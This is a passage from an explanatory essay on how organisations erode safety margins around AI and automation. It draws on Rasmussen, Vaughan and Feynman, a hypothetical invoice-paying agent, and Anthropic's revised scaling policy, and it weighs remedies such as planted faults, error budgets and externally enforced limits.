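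In one of the letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of skill is harmless. Doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may spend their attention on other parts of the examination, and this becomes unsafe only if they lose the abilities they need when the AI is absent or wrong. That seems right, and it means a hospital has to measure its doctors' performance separately with and without AI.

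### How organisations use up a margin

An organisation can lose its safety margin even if everyone in it works hard and follows instructions. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave the classic account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as bounded by three limits: bankruptcy, more work than the staff can bear, and accident. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid exhaustion, and both efforts tend to bring the organisation closer to an accident. People usually know their costs and workload, but they can't see how close they are to an accident.

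Several safeguards can make this drift harder to notice, because neglecting one has no visible effect while the others work. At the invoice company, the clerk might stop phoning suppliers, the finance director might release payments at noon instead of 4 p.m., and the IT department might let the agent edit the supplier register, each relying on precautions that the others have dropped.

Small increases can use up a safety margin quickly. If managers raise the agent's €10,000 cap by half after each quiet year, it goes to €15,000, €22,500, €33,750 and then €50,625. The €40,000 margin is gone after four years, though no single increase looked reckless. The quiet years do little to justify these increases. If 100 invoices a year fall in the newly permitted range and all go well, the rule of three shows only that the error rate there is below about 3%.

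The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the shuttle disaster. From 1981, engineers sometimes found that hot gas had eroded the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle kept flying. As safe flights accumulated, they came to treat erosion as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the managers had mostly followed their organisation's rules, so following them more closely would not have prevented the accident.

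The shuttle's managers claimed a safety factor of three for its seals. On one flight, gas had eroded a seal a third of the way through its radius, and tests suggested that a seal would fail only when the erosion reached the full radius. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. He argued that a bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, because something is happening that the engineers don't understand.

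Both accounts come largely from studying disasters. Investigators rarely examine organisations that rightly relaxed a rule, so these cases can't show how often drift ends in an accident. Some rules are too strict, and people learn this by experience. One way to tell learning from drift is to ask whether the evidence for a new limit came from a test that the limit could have failed, or only from nothing having gone wrong yet. The same question applies to Google's option to raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it.

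### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause training with a weaker rule, under which it would not pause unilaterally unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone.

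Critics saw the change as abandoning a safety limit when it became expensive to keep. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm.

The episode fits Rasmussen's account fairly well, since commercial pressure moved Anthropic towards a boundary whose position nobody knew. It fits Vaughan's less well, because Anthropic changed its rule openly and gave reasons, rather than slowly getting used to breaking it. One of those reasons, the weakness of the tests, is a real problem for any threshold. The episode is not good evidence that margins make people careless, because Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards had reduced the danger. It does show that a developer can withdraw a limit it has set for itself, and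 is most likely to do so when the limit is about to put it at a disadvantage.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Planting faults is probably the best-supported remedy for reduced vigilance. It makes faults less rare, and people tend to miss rare things. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that volunteers looking for a tool among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. If five invoices in 1,000 are wrong, adding 45 false ones raises the share of wrong invoices to nearly 5% and costs €180 in additional checks. The clerk will probably also query more good invoices. The company must be able to remove every planted invoice before making any payments, and should vary the planted invoices so the clerk can't learn to recognise them.

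Seeing an automated aid fail seems to make people check it more carefully than a warning does. In an experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, operators who had seen a decision aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than operators who had only heard that it could fail. Some operators still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Unannounced drills are good for measurement, but they may not teach people much. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) tested this on more than 19,000 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Trained staff failed less often than untrained staff, but the difference was under two percentage points. Drilling the fallback itself is still worthwhile because it reveals practical faults, such as an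 out-of-date supplier list, that the company can fix without changing anyone's habits.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI as a remedy for lost skill, but there is little evidence that it works. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the system arrived. If their skills really declined, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback on what the doctor missed might work better than ordinary work with the AI switched off, but that would need to be tested.

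An error budget limits how much of its safety margin an organisation can use up. Google popularised the method for running online services. Managers agree in advance how many failures they will accept in a period, and once they reach that number, they stop making risky changes until the next period. For example, a company whose AI system pays its suppliers might allow 150 wrong payments a year, or about 37 a quarter. After the 37th, nobody may raise the cap on payments or add a new type of supplier until the quarter ends. Managers can still trade safety for speed, but they have to keep count of the failures. Most of the evidence for the method comes from engineers reporting on their own companies.

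Error budgets count only the errors that someone notices, so complacency can make them misleading. If the clerk becomes careless and notices only half the errors, 60 wrong payments look like 30, and the company appears to have room for more. Someone else should therefore recheck a random sample of payments. An error budget is also useless for a failure that the company couldn't survive even once.

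For failures of that kind, the company needs a limit that its managers can't waive by themselves. The evidence for this comes from a handful of cases, not experiments. Anthropic was free to drop its pledge, whereas Waymo could not overrule California's ban on freeway driving. An outsider may be slow to lift a limit that has become pointless, and may know less about the system than the people who run it. But the invoice company could have its bank enforce the cap and raise it only with an outside auditor's consent. A finance director who wanted to raise the cap to clear a December backlog would then have to convince an auditor who gains nothing from clearing it.
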